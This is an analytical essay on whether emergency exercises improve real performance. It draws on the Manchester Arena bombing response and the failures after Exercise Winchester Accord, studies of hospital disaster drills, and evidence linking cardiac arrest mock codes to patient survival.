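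Calling the evidence "strong" is easier to defend for the distribution plan than for anything else in the study, because the staff's accounts of the plan agree with the Inquiry's. The Inquiry had no reason to flatter the ambulance service and criticised it severely on other matters. The evidence that individual staff performed better because they had taken part in exercises is suggestive at best.

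### Exercise Winchester Accord

Britain's emergency services are supposed to follow the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). Commanders from each service should meet at one place near the scene, share what they know and assess the risks together. If they cannot meet, they should at least communicate effectively. In Greater Manchester, the first steps depended heavily on one police inspector, the Force Duty Officer, who took initial command of a major incident from the police control room.

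In May 2016 the emergency services rehearsed a terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, in an exercise called Winchester Accord. It went badly. Michael Lawlor, a fire officer, told the Inquiry that fire and ambulance crews were waiting for the Force Duty Officer or the police firearms commander to call them forward (Counter Terror Business, *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*). The firearms commander made contact only when told to by the police officer coordinating the exercise.

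Lawlor put the resulting delay at an hour and a half, while the BBC's *Manchester Arena attack* gives more than two hours for the ambulance triage teams. The ambulance service warned in its debrief that the delay "would have unequivocally resulted in unnecessary loss of life". The Force Duty Officer was also overwhelmed, according to *A Litany of Failure*, a commentary on the Inquiry's report by a writer with a policing background.

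A year later both faults recurred. The inspector on duty "quickly became overburdened", according to the Inquiry (quoted in Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, 2022). After mistaken reports of gunfire, he declared Operation Plato, the police response to a roaming gun attack, but did not tell the fire and ambulance services. They could not reach him because callers had swamped his phone line. He later maintained that he had deliberately not told them, but *A Litany of Failure* notes that Saunders found many inconsistencies in this account.

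These failures left the scene short of paramedics and firefighters. Only three paramedics ever entered the City Room, and only one worked there during the first 44 minutes, according to the Jersey Evening Post. The first fire engine arrived more than two hours after the explosion. Fire crews carry stretchers suited to moving casualties out of such a place, and the Inquiry found that they would have been a great help. Most members of the other services did not notice that the firefighters were missing.

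The crews did not lack courage. The Inquiry heard from firefighters who were angry and ashamed that they had not joined the rescue, and Saunders was satisfied that paramedics would have gone in if asked. Unarmed police officers were already working in the City Room without special protection. Their commander there, the paramedic and the firearms officers all judged it safe enough for other rescuers. Nobody asked the commander what he thought, so the people deciding whether to send crews in did not have the best available information about the danger.

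The Inquiry concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better. It found a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos, who was eight, could have survived, and no possibility of survival for the other 20.

### Why the faults were still there a year later

The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh's *Manchester* recounts that a panel of experts instructed by the Inquiry concluded that JESIP had "substantially failed in all organisations". At one stage Saunders suggested abandoning JESIP because it had failed in earlier incidents too. The witnesses persuaded him that its principles were right and that the problem lay in applying them. He called for more practice, "and the right sort of practice".

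The services had received several warnings. Exercise Sherman, in July 2016, simulated an attack in the City Room itself, according to The Independent. Counsel to the Inquiry said that the issues from the exercises all arose again in some form on the night of the attack. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that the police inspectorate had also raised concerns with an assistant chief constable, about six months before the attack, about the force's response plans, which relied too heavily on the Force Duty Officer.

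The police noticed that the Force Duty Officer had struggled in Winchester Accord, but they misread the reason. *A Litany of Failure* explains that the exercise was also testing whether the officer could work from force headquarters instead of the usual control room. Those involved blamed the overload on the change of location and did not recognise that the officer could be overloaded anywhere. Testing a new location was reasonable, but it gave them an easy excuse for the poor result. Retired inspector June Roby, who devised part of the exercise, told the Inquiry that nobody had tested the role "to its fullest extent", and that she had not known at the time how long the delay was.

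Lawlor and a colleague decided that the services needed joint briefings, which took place in January and February 2017, eight or nine months after the exercise. But a briefing reminds people of a procedure, and this one still depended on a call from someone who would have too much to do. Greater Manchester Police have since admitted that they did not act on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the Force Duty Officer. This may be partly because budget cuts had badly reduced the force's planning team.

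After the bombing, the emergency services took only weeks to introduce simple measures that directly addressed their communication problem. According to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, the services had a shared radio channel by the end of May, which control rooms tested three times a day. In June they got a dedicated phone line to the Force Duty Officer. These measures might not have prevented every failure, but nothing suggests they would have been much harder to introduce in the summer of 2016.

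The exercises also left out parts of the response that later failed. Ebrahimi reported in The National that John Fletcher, who planned for major incidents at the fire service, complained in evidence that police officers in exercises disengaged once they had neutralised the threat instead of helping with casualties. The fire service repeatedly left North West Fire Control, the separate organisation that takes its emergency calls and sends out its crews, out of exercises. The Inquiry recommended that joint exercises include fire control, and ordinary ambulance crews as well as specialist teams. The ambulance service's director of operations later told a hearing that including ordinary crews would mean training 6,000 staff and take years.

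*A Litany of Failure* also reports, from the Inquiry's findings, that Greater Manchester Police had held over 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the attack, or about one a week. The total presumably includes both major exercises and much smaller ones, and in a force of several thousand officers most people would have attended few of them. Even so, the force can't have failed simply because it held too few exercises. Holding more wouldn't necessarily have changed its reliance on one inspector answering one jammed phone.

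### Comparing the hospitals with the emergency services

The hospitals had rehearsed more recently. Socrates took place less than eight weeks before the attack, compared with ten months for Sherman and a year for Winchester Accord, and hospital interviewees stressed how fresh the exercise was in their minds. But if the count of 100 is right, the police had probably held some other relevant exercise in the previous few weeks, and the joint briefings were only three or four months old. Familiarity depended on when the inspector and commanders on duty had last practised working with the other services, which we can't work out from the total number of exercises an organisation held.

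The hospitals also followed up better. They corrected some faults within weeks, and the ambulance service put a draft plan to use because the exercise had shown that hospitals could cope with the numbers in it. The emergency services had a year to correct the faults that Winchester Accord revealed, but the main ones remained. This is the clearest contrast between the two, although it is partly because the hospitals' faults were easier to fix. A hospital can often decide by itself to change how it supplies blood, while several services have to agree on a new procedure for calling crews forward.

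The emergency services at the scene had more to coordinate than the hospitals did. Two police forces, the ambulance service, the fire service and fire control all had to exchange information. Greater Manchester Police had a contingency plan for the Arena that British Transport Police, who were responsible for policing there, did not know about. Each hospital had to coordinate many departments, but it had one management and one building, and the plan for distributing patients spared it much of the negotiation with other organisations. One interviewee said that each hospital already knew it would get ten patients, so nobody had to ring and ask. The services at the scene still needed to talk to each other, and they did not.

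The emergency services also faced harder conditions at the scene. Commanders had to allow for a gunman or a second bomb, and they had little time. According to HSJ's *Inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing calls for review of capacity*, only seven of the ambulance service's 319 available vehicles could deploy immediately. Experts thought the same would almost certainly happen in a similar attack anywhere else in the country. More rehearsal would not have freed more ambulances. The hospitals, by contrast, worked in safe buildings and mostly gave injured patients the same care as on any other day, though to far more of them at once.

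The two results are also linked, because the slow evacuation gave hospitals extra time to clear space and call in staff. The Inquiry observed that the British system emphasises getting hospitals ready before sending patients to them, whereas France tries to get the injured to hospital as soon as possible by any available means. Lucy Jarvis, who later had a 14-hour operation, waited two hours on the floor of the station concourse. The hospitals may have been orderly partly because people like her were left waiting. Saunders accepted that the distribution plan had worked but was concerned about the waits.

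The evidence is also unbalanced, because lawyers for bereaved families questioned police officers in public about what had gone wrong, while researchers asked hospital staff in confidence what had helped them. If the methods had been swapped, the hospitals would probably look somewhat worse and the emergency services somewhat better. The difference would probably remain, though, because the Inquiry praised the distribution of patients and established in detail how the joint response broke down.

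Comparing two tasks within the ambulance service avoids some of these problems. On the same night, with the same managers and budget, the service distributed patients among hospitals well but sent far too few paramedics into the City Room. The general quality of its management or funding therefore can't explain the whole difference. The date of its last exercise can't either, because the service had also practised managing casualties at the scene during Socrates. The better explanation is that Socrates had tested a workable procedure for distributing patients, while entry to the City Room still depended on information from the police. But the two tasks also differed in how dangerous they were and how many organisations they involved, so this comparison does not isolate the value of a tested plan.

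The hospitals had both exercised recently and corrected their faults, so their case can't show which mattered more. To separate the two, researchers would need a hospital that had exercised recently but corrected nothing, or one that had corrected its faults and then not exercised for years. For the emergency services, follow-up looks more important than recency. If they had repeated Winchester Accord a week before the bombing and changed nothing, the Force Duty Officer might have remembered to call the fire service, but he would still have had too many tasks and a blocked phone line. A dedicated line installed in 2016 would have been available that night even if no one remembered the exercise.

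## Do organisations that exercise more often perform better?

Greater Manchester Police apparently held about one relevant exercise a week for two years and still failed on the night of the Arena attack. This one case can't show whether frequency matters, because the force might have done even worse with fewer exercises. Comparing many organisations that exercise at different rates is a fairer test. In the most direct comparison, hospitals that had done more exercises performed better, but this was measured in another exercise, not a real emergency. Studies that followed organisations over several exercises have had mixed results.

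### Hospitals with three or more exercises

Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, ran a tabletop exercise about hazardous materials for hospitals across an American state. They scored each hospital with an evaluation tool they had developed, then examined which of six characteristics were associated with a higher score: the number of hazardous-materials exercises the hospital had taken part in over the previous three years, whether it had done an earlier exercise on CHEMPACK (the federal stockpile of nerve-agent antidotes), its size, whether it was a teaching hospital, its staff's training in preparedness, and the participants' years of experience.

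Hospitals that had taken part in three or more exercises scored significantly higher than the rest. Size, teaching status, training and years of experience made no significant difference.

This is better evidence than a survey of how prepared people feel, because the researchers scored what the hospitals did. Finding no difference by size or teaching status also counts against the most obvious confounder, that rich hospitals both exercise more and perform better. But good management could still explain the result, since a hospital with an energetic emergency planner probably joins every exercise on offer and also keeps its plan up to date. The result also needs repeating, because with six characteristics tested, there was about a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if none of them mattered.

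The main limitation is that performance was measured in an exercise. People who have done three tabletops expect the facilitator to introduce a complication halfway through, and they remember to say whom they would notify. In a real chemical spill, contaminated patients may walk into the emergency department before anybody has called. The night staff must then put on protective suits and wash the patients, and they may not be the people who discussed this well in the tabletop.

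*Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* also counted only hazardous-materials exercises, the same subject as the test. The result therefore fits the idea that rehearsal makes people familiar with a particular kind of emergency. It is weak evidence about whether ten flood exercises would help a hospital cope better with a chemical spill. And because the top group was "three or more", the result can't show whether thirty exercises are better than three. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, at about ten drills a year, would have reached thirty in the same period.

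### Organisations scored more than once

Another approach is to score the same organisation before and after it exercises. Its size and location stay the same, so they can't explain a change in its score.

The biggest improvement was at Yoseftal Hospital in Eilat, southern Israel, which has 65 beds and no other hospital within 200 kilometres. In October 2023, during the war, the health ministry ran a mass-casualty drill there and found many gaps. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* (Katz-Dana, Shiri and colleagues, 2025) reports that visiting trainers then held four days of trauma workshops, six medium-sized simulations and a hospital-wide simulation with 45 patients. Eighty doctors and nurses took part. In the ministry's first drill, team leaders had not communicated with the person in charge of the response, and nobody had opened the holding area for patients waiting to move on. In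 its second drill, about a week after the last simulation, staff did both well.

The programme also revealed faults that more practice could not have fixed. The hospital had no protocol for very large blood transfusions, and its route to the helicopter depended on a single lift.

Katz-Dana and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison hospital. The ministry described the two drills in words rather than scoring them, and the staff had received new procedures and skills training as well as exercises. It is still hard to believe that a hospital would have changed so much within weeks without intervention. The second drill can't show how much of the improvement would have lasted a year, or whether the staff would have done as well with 45 real patients.

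Two full-scale aircraft-accident exercises, held in 2008 and 2010, had less even results. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* reports that command at the accident scene rose from 3 points to 15, regional command rose from 15 to 18, and hospital command stayed at 17. Scene command was the only part below the approved level in 2008, so it had the most room to improve. Exercises may usually produce large gains where an organisation is weak and small ones elsewhere. But a single very low score is also likely to rise the next time by chance, for example because a different commander is on duty.

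The evidence closest to a negative result comes from Dutch hospitals. In *Disaster Exercises to Prepare Hospitals for Mass-Casualty Incidents*, Verheul, Dückers and colleagues (2018) collected 32 evaluation reports on exercises for hospitals' strategic crisis teams and compared the number of items for improvement in the first and last reports that the hospitals submitted. If the teams were learning, the later lists should have been shorter. The number of items fell in six categories, rose in six and stayed the same in two, which is about what one would expect if nothing had changed. The study could not establish that team members learned from taking part.

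I think this is weak evidence that the teams learned nothing. A list can grow because the second scenario was harder or the second evaluator more candid, and a count gives a missing armband the same weight as a missing surgeon. Only 22 per cent of the reports used a structured template for the items, so comparing one list with another is risky. The study shows more convincingly that the hospitals could not have learned from their own paperwork whether they were improving, since only 30 per cent of the items related to any objective of the exercise.

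The longest series comes from Israel, where the health ministry repeatedly inspects hospitals' readiness for a mass poisoning or chemical attack. Siman-Tov, Davidson and Adini (2020), in *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats*, followed 23 hospitals through five inspections over a decade. Average scores out of 100 rose from 74 to 91 for training and exercises and from 87 to 96 for written procedures, but only from 96 to 97 for staff knowledge.

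More than half of the hospitals already had full marks for knowledge at the first inspection, so the score had little room to rise even if staff learned from a decade of extra training and exercises. The researchers suggest that staff did well partly because every emergency department had checklists to hand and did not rely on memory.

The hospitals' overall preparedness score also rose, from 88 to 95, but this can't be counted as a benefit of exercising because training and exercises are one of the four parts of the score. Siman-Tov and colleagues argue that regular inspections kept the hospitals ready, though they concede that the inspections may have improved only the scores. The hospitals had received the benchmarks months before the first inspection, and the ministry could stop a hospital that failed the most important ones from admitting patients.

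### What people gain from taking part

Other studies compare people who have taken part in an exercise with people who have not. This is a crude measure of frequency, and the outcomes are usually self-reported.

Peterson and Perry (1999), in *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants*, studied how two exercises, one on hazardous materials and one on medical mass casualties, affected professional firefighters' opinions. They used a quasi-experimental design, meaning they made a planned comparison but did not assign people to groups at random. Successful exercises improved the firefighters' opinion of their teamwork, training and equipment, and of how effective the network of responding agencies was. The effect on their opinion of the planning was unclear.

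That unclear result may be a good sign. An exercise that exposes a bad plan should lower people's opinion of it, and in Manchester, staff who had taken part in exercises were more likely to say that the real response had revealed limitations in the plan. Lower ratings of a plan may therefore mean that staff learned more, which makes such ratings hard to interpret whether they rise or fall.

von der Forst, Germann and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a full-scale mass casualty exercise on hospital staff*, surveyed staff at Heidelberg University Hospital before and after an exercise in November 2023. About 140 staff took part in the exercise. The researchers collected 669 usable responses, 142 of them from people who had been in at least one disaster exercise at the hospital. Those people rated their own knowledge much higher than the others did, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations on each of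 four measures. A difference of 0.8 is large by the usual convention.

People who had never taken part also reported being more familiar with the hospital's plan after the exercise, with scores rising from 0.36 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their reported knowledge of their own practical tasks, such as where to find materials, stayed about the same. Talk about the exercise may well spread through a hospital and remind everyone that there is a plan, without passing on the practical details. However, most people who answered the second survey had not answered the first, and von der Forst and colleagues caution that something other than the exercise could explain the change.

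In the same survey, staff who took part in the 2023 exercise averaged between 0.79 and 1.00 on the four measures, whether or not they had also taken part in earlier exercises. If one recent exercise brings people that close to the top of the scale, a second can't add much to their scores. High scores are easy to get, though, because most of the questions were yes-or-no questions about things like whether staff knew where to report, and a nurse could answer yes and still go to the wrong entrance.

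### What the reviews could and could not find

None of these studies relates the number of exercises to performance in a real disaster. Cardiac arrests happen often enough in hospitals for researchers to compare the number of rehearsals with the number of deaths, but the reviews of disaster exercises show that studies rarely measure performance in a real event.

The largest review is *What is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), which ASPR TRACIE summarises. It covered 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Apart from participants' greater knowledge and confidence, the most common benefit was that organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies reported any long-term effect on how people did their jobs or on a real response.

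*Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) found 20 studies of full-scale exercises, all of them observational. Nineteen measured only reactions and learning, the two lower levels of Kirkpatrick's scheme. Learning here includes performance during the exercise, which in some studies meant how long tasks took or whether participants sorted patients correctly. The other study compared an exercise with the response to a shooting six months later at the STEM School in Highlands Ranch, Colorado. It covered both how responders performed and how many patients died, but only for one exercise and one shooting.

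Pek and colleagues also could not tell whether the organisations had held smaller exercises before the full-scale one. Unless published studies record how many exercises came before, reviewers cannot combine the studies to find out whether the number mattered.

The share of studies that rely on participants' confidence or knowledge depends on which studies a review includes. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2024) selected 36 studies from about 2,840 records. Nine of them, a quarter, assessed participants, six by evaluating them before and after an exercise and three by surveying them afterwards. Seventeen relied on observers or debriefs, and five used data about the patients in the exercise. The other five did not explain how they obtained their results.

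Ratwatte and colleagues conclude that learning from Emergo Train, the whiteboard simulation that Manchester used in Exercise Socrates, "made a significant difference" to the response to a real emergency. The 36 studies they reviewed are poor support for this, because all the kinds of evidence they list are ways of judging an exercise rather than a real response, and they did not assess the studies' quality. They have better support for their more modest conclusion that whiteboard exercises expose many of the same gaps in plans and resources as live ones.

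Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022), in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, found no randomised trials among 22 studies, and consider the benefit in real events "almost impossible to quantify". Their indirect argument for exercises is that the problems exercises reveal, such as poor communication and unclear roles, are largely the ones that reviewers find after real disasters. This suggests that exercises test the right things, but it could also mean that organisations keep finding the same problems in exercises and then meet them again in real disasters.

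### Why a count may predict so little

Even if exercises work well, the number an organisation has held could be a poor guide to its performance, partly because of diminishing returns. Suppose that a hospital starts with a score of 60 out of 100, and that each exercise closes half of the remaining gap. Its score would be 80 after one exercise, 90 after two, 95 after three and almost 100 after ten. Hospitals that had held three exercises would score 35 points higher than hospitals that had held none, but a researcher who compared three exercises with ten would find a difference of only about five points, and might wrongly conclude that exercises were nearly useless.

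Rules also make the effect of frequency hard to study. If a regulator demands one live exercise every three years, most hospitals will hold exactly one, which leaves researchers hardly any variation to compare. Some hospitals will also choose an easy scenario on a quiet afternoon, because the rule doesn't require a difficult one. Rules also affect which exercises are counted. Ratwatte and colleagues explain that British hospitals could use Emergo Train to meet the requirement for a live exercise for almost a decade, until 2016. Socrates, which used Emergo Train, took place in 2017, so a count of live exercises under the new rule would have left out the exercise that Manchester's hospital staff valued most.

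Poor performance can also lead to more exercises. Yoseftal Hospital held its burst of simulations because the ministry had found it unprepared. Someone who compared the number of exercises each Israeli hospital held that month with the ministry's first findings could have concluded that exercises made hospitals worse. Similarly, people who take a lot of medicine are on average sicker than people who take none.

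The largest problem is probably that exercises differ so much in quality and follow-up. In *A national study of in-hospital preparedness for Mass Casualty Incidents and disasters*, 56 per cent of respondents said their hospital held a disaster exercise at least once a year, but only 42 per cent reported a structured evaluation afterwards. Fewer than half said the hospital's command group had taken part in an exercise in the past year. Of the 22 studies that Ledbury and colleagues reviewed, nine mentioned no action to correct the problems the exercise had revealed. The reviewers suspect that organisers put so much work into staging the exercise that they come to see their job as finished once it is over.

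*Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* (Waring, Moisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and linked learning to features that the number of exercises doesn't measure. These included realistic problems that agencies had to solve together, enough time to review mistakes and try again, and a debrief that returned to the aims of the exercise. One exercise with all of these might teach as much as several without them. *Hurricane Irene Here, Gone and Back Again* describes a hospital that credited one very realistic hurricane exercise in 2009 with improving its response to a real hurricane in 2011. A single success is weak evidence, but it shows how a hospital that has run few exercises could be well prepared.

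A small example shows how much this mixing can hide. Imagine eight hospitals that would each score 50 in a disaster without any exercises. Four fix the faults their exercises reveal, and gain five points per exercise. The other four hold exercises only to satisfy a rule, and gain nothing.

| Exercises in three years | Score of the hospital that corrects faults | Score of the hospital that does not |
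|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 65 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 |

Among the four hospitals that correct their faults, the correlation between exercises and scores is 1. Across all eight it falls to 0.38, so the number of exercises accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation in scores. If the regulator pressed the other four into holding two more exercises each, still without correcting anything, the correlation would become −0.28. Hospitals that exercise more would then tend to score lower, even though no exercise had lowered any hospital's score and the four that correct their faults still gained five points from each one.

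The correlation would be even harder to detect in real disasters, because some bring more casualties or happen at worse times. If this luck doubled the variance of the scores in the table, the correlation of 0.38 would drop to about 0.27. A researcher would then need roughly 110 hospitals that had all been through a disaster to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that exercises don't work, and a strong one, such as the difference that Agboola and colleagues found, would be poor evidence for requiring more of them. Hospitals that chose to hold three exercises may also have been more likely to act on the results. If a regulator forced the others to hold three, they might do so without performing any better.

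## What do cardiac arrest drills show, where drills and deaths can both be counted?

Hospitals deal with cardiac arrests, in which a patient's heart stops pumping, far more often than with disasters, so researchers can check whether more drills go with fewer deaths. The American Heart Association's *Mock Code Training Guide* (2026) estimates that about 292,000 people a year have a cardiac arrest in American hospitals, and that 23.6 per cent of the adults and 45.2 per cent of the children live to be discharged. More drills tend to go with higher survival, but the evidence that drills cause it is much weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

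An arrest also resembles a disaster in that an improvised team responds to it. *Longitudinal exploration of in situ mock code events* (Clarke, Julie and colleagues, 2018) describes a Californian teaching hospital where ward nurses, intensive care nurses, pharmacists, respiratory therapists and trainee doctors from several specialties answer the alarm. Many of the doctors are on the team for only a month, so its members may never have worked together before.

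### What happens in a mock code

A mock code is a practice response to a cardiac arrest, named after "code blue", a common hospital call for help. In the Californian drills, organisers chose a nurse just before the start and described a newly admitted patient. The nurse went to assess the patient, a manikin, and found it had no pulse and was not breathing. The nurse then had a "Code Blue Drill" announced over the loudspeakers, and the hospital's usual team came with no advance warning.

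The team treats the manikin as it would a patient. One person starts chest compressions and another gives breaths, which together are called cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Others attach a defibrillator, a machine that delivers an electric shock, and prepare adrenaline. A shock helps only with certain heart rhythms, so the team must check the rhythm first.

*Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes After Implementation of Moderate Fidelity In Situ Simulation* (Woodard, McKeta and colleagues, 2024) describes how facilitators ran such drills in a children's heart unit in South Carolina. One used a tablet to change the readings on the bedside monitor, another answered questions about the patient, and a third timed the team's actions. They stopped the drill after about 10 minutes and held a debriefing of the same length. Participants discussed what had gone well or badly, and the facilitators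 told them how long the team had taken to give adrenaline or a shock. The team received its scorecard by email within a day or so.

### Survival in hospitals that drill more

The largest study, *Hospitals with More-active Participation in Conducting Standardized In-situ Mock Codes* (Josey, Smith and colleagues, 2018), covers 26 hospitals owned by Banner Health, a company in the western United States. The hospitals ran 572 mock codes (cardiac arrest drills) in 2016 and 2017, and each hospital chose how many to run. The researchers divided the hospitals into three groups by size and called a hospital "more active" if it ran more drills per bed than the median for its group. The more active hospitals ran a median of 17.6 drills per 100 beds a year, and the others ran a median of 3.2.

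In 2017 these hospitals recorded 3,289 patients with cardiac arrests. It would take about 164 disasters, each with 20 critically injured patients, to reach the same number. Survival to discharge was 42.8 per cent in the more active hospitals and 31.8 per cent in the others, or 11 more survivors per 100 patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.62, so the more active hospitals had 38 per cent fewer deaths per survivor, but the risk of death was only about 16 per cent lower (57.2 against 68.2 per cent).

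The overall difference of 11 survivors per 100 arrests is probably too high, even as a description of these hospitals. Among hospitals with more than 200 beds, which had roughly three-quarters of the arrests judging by the published rates, the difference was only 6 per 100. Among medium-sized hospitals it was 24. Among the smallest hospitals, the more active ones did slightly worse, though with only 208 arrests this could easily be chance. The published rates also imply that the more active group had a larger share of its arrests in medium-sized hospitals, where survival was higher anyway, which widened the overall difference. Josey and colleagues estimate that the extra drills may have saved 151 lives, or about 9 per 100 arrests.

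Two earlier studies each followed one children's hospital over time. *Simulation-based mock codes significantly correlate with improved pediatric patient cardiopulmonary arrest survival* (Andreatta, Saxton and colleagues, 2011) describes a programme that called mock codes at random times and at an increasing rate over four years. Survival rose to about 50 per cent and stayed there for three years. Josey and colleagues give the starting rate as 33 per cent. Survival correlated with the number of mock codes at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Knight and colleagues (2014) reported that survival rose from 40.3 to 60.9 per cent in a hospital that introduced monthly drills.

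Both hospitals gained about 20 survivors per 100 arrests, but Josey and colleagues calculated that the first held about 15 mock codes per 100 beds a year and the second only 4. If the drills caused both gains, their quality, or who took part, may matter more than their number once a hospital holds a modest number of them. But this comparison covers only two hospitals, which may have differed in many other ways.

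### A randomised trial and some very small studies

Cardiac arrests are also common enough for a randomised trial. The ICU-RESUS trial ran from 2016 to 2021 in 18 children's intensive care units in the United States. *Identification of post-cardiac arrest blood pressure thresholds associated with outcomes in children*, a later analysis of its data, describes how the trial randomly assigned which units received a training programme and when. Staff practised CPR on a manikin at the bedside and held structured debriefings after real arrests. The programme did not significantly increase the share of children who survived with a good neurological outcome, the trial's main measure.

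This result deserves more weight than any from the before-and-after studies, because better-run units could not choose to train more. But the study tested bedside CPR practice and debriefing, rather than surprise drills for a whole team. Intensive care staff also see many real arrests, so they may have less to gain from practice than ward staff. Cashen and colleagues examined the details of this kind of bedside training and found none associated with survival with a good neurological outcome. Staff at the three sites that improved most were more likely to have practised in the past month than staff at the three that improved least, but comparing the extremes of a small group often produces differences that mean little.

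The other studies without a clear benefit are too small to be conclusive. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice and Patient Outcome* (Hazwani, Alosaimi and colleagues, 2020) compared arrests on children's wards in Riyadh before and after a programme of two or three drills a month. *Evaluation of the Effect of Mock Code Simulations on Code Blue Outcomes* (Ismail and Kattan, 2026) made the same comparison for adults at another Saudi hospital, which held five drills. Neither study found a significant change in survival. Woodard and colleagues found a significant change in South Carolina, but with even fewer patients.

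| Setting | Arrests | Survival with fewer or no drills | Survival with more drills | Extra survivors per 100 arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner Health, 26 hospitals | 3,289 | 31.8% | 42.8% | 11 |
| Adult hospital, Saudi Arabia (alive at 28 days) | 37 | 60.0% | 47.1% | −13 |
| Children's wards, Riyadh | 32 | 61.5% | 78.9% | 17 |
| Children's heart unit, South Carolina | 19 | 0% | 64.3% | 64 |

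A researcher would need about 300 arrests in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in survival from 31.8 to 42.8 per cent. The three small studies include 88 arrests in total. The Saudi results are therefore compatible with a large benefit or none, and the improvement in South Carolina is based on 5 children who died before the drills began and 9 out of 14 who survived afterwards. The South Carolina hospital also introduced an early warning score and a rapid response team in the year the drills started. Woodard and colleagues call the improvement an observation rather than an association.

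These studies also measured what staff did in real arrests, with mixed results. In Riyadh, staff started CPR after an average of 1.16 minutes, down from 1.38. The difference is 0.22 minutes, or about 13 seconds, although the paper's text gives it as 22 seconds. At the other Saudi hospital, the clearest change was in record-keeping. Staff recorded the timing of the two-minute pulse checks in 94 per cent of arrests, up from 30 per cent, but the rise in the checks themselves was not statistically significant. The median time to the first shock rose from 6 minutes to 11, though very few patients needed a shock.

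### Could better hospitals simply hold more drills?

In before-and-after studies, drills can appear to have caused an improvement that was happening anyway. Survival after cardiac arrest has risen slowly over the past decade or so, according to *Rapid-cycle deliberate practice versus after-event debriefing clinical simulation in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*. Hospitals have also changed their equipment and intensive care as well as their training. The correlation of 0.87 in the study by Andreatta and colleagues does little to rule out other causes, because drills and survival will be strongly correlated if a hospital holds more drills every year while survival is rising for some other reason.

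The Banner study avoids this problem because it compares hospitals in the same year. Its weakness is that each hospital decided how much to drill, so those that drilled more may also have had better equipment or more experienced nurses. Hospitals that hold more mock codes probably also follow treatment guidelines more closely, and TCTMD's *For In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Patients, Quality Care Tied to Better Survival* reports that closer adherence went with better survival among 35,283 adults at 261 American hospitals.

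An Israeli study illustrates how much such differences can distort a comparison. *Outcomes of in-hospital cardiac arrest managed with and without a specialized code team* covers 360 resuscitations at Soroka University Medical Center. Patients treated by the dedicated team were four times as likely to survive to discharge as those treated by ward staff (7.6 against 1.9 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients, the estimated ratio fell to about two, with enough uncertainty that the team might have made no difference or even done harm.

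Josey and colleagues adjusted only for each hospital's expected death rate given how ill its patients were, and the odds ratio stayed at 0.62. They also point out that overall mortality was about the same in both groups, which is reasonable evidence against the more active hospitals simply being better in general. But those hospitals may still have been better at resuscitation in particular, for instance because they had more defibrillators on the wards. They may also have been quicker to agree with dying patients not to attempt resuscitation, which would have removed many hopeless cases from the count.

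The count of arrests may be too high. It works out at 15 per 1,000 admissions, while the American Heart Association gives a range of 1.2 to 10 for adults in industrialised countries. The researchers identified arrests from diagnosis and procedure codes, which may have picked up some patients whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital. If one group of hospitals had a larger share of these patients than the other, the comparison of survival would be misleading.

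The published confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.54 to 0.72, is also too narrow, because its calculation treats patients in the same hospital as independent cases. If 5 per cent of the variation in survival were between hospitals rather than between patients, the interval would be roughly 0.42 to 0.91. This wider interval still favours the more active hospitals, but it includes much smaller benefits.

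The hospitals that drilled more were not better at CPR or teamwork in the drills, which is the hardest finding to reconcile with the view that drilling improved survival. They were somewhat more likely to give a shock within two minutes (35.0 against 25.8 per cent of the relevant drills). If the same gap existed in real arrests, and every extra prompt shock saved a life, there would be about 9 more survivors per 100 patients who needed a shock. The gain across all cardiac arrest patients would be smaller, because many have a rhythm that a shock can't treat. Faster shocks could therefore explain only part of the difference in survival.

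Staff also got little practice. If eight people attend each drill, as Woodard and colleagues expected, 17.6 drills a year provide about 141 places. A 100-bed hospital with two clinical staff per bed would have less than one place per person each year, in drills lasting at most five minutes. That little practice is unlikely to raise survival much through familiarity alone. Drills could also have helped by revealing missing equipment or unclear procedures that the hospital then corrected for everyone, but Josey and colleagues did not measure this.

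The evidence that practice can change what staff do is better. Panchal, Norton and colleagues, in *Low dose- high frequency, case based psychomotor CPR training improves compression fraction*, found that staff kept up compressions for a larger share of the time in real arrests after short, frequent practice. Clarke and colleagues found that this share also rose across 57 mock codes over three years, by about 1.8 percentage points every six months, but the time to adrenaline and to the first shock did not change significantly. They suspect that ward nurses hesitated to use the defibrillator before a doctor arrived. A clear rule that nurses may give the first shock might solve that problem, but practising compressions would not.

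Recent reviews and guidelines have not resolved the question. *The Impact of ACLS Training in the Management of Cardiac Arrest*, a 2025 review of 11 studies of advanced life support courses, reports that all eight studies that looked at survival to discharge linked it to training. That consistency is a reason for suspicion, because even if training works, some small studies should have disappointing results by chance. The American Heart Association's 2026 guide says that training in real patient areas has a positive effect on survival when hospitals add it to other teaching. But its 2025 guidelines on education, *Part 12*, list demonstrating an effect on clinical outcomes as a goal for future research.

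Mock codes probably save some lives on ordinary wards, where staff rarely see a cardiac arrest but must handle the first few minutes. The true benefit is probably well below 11 extra survivors per 100 arrests, and it could be close to zero in intensive care.

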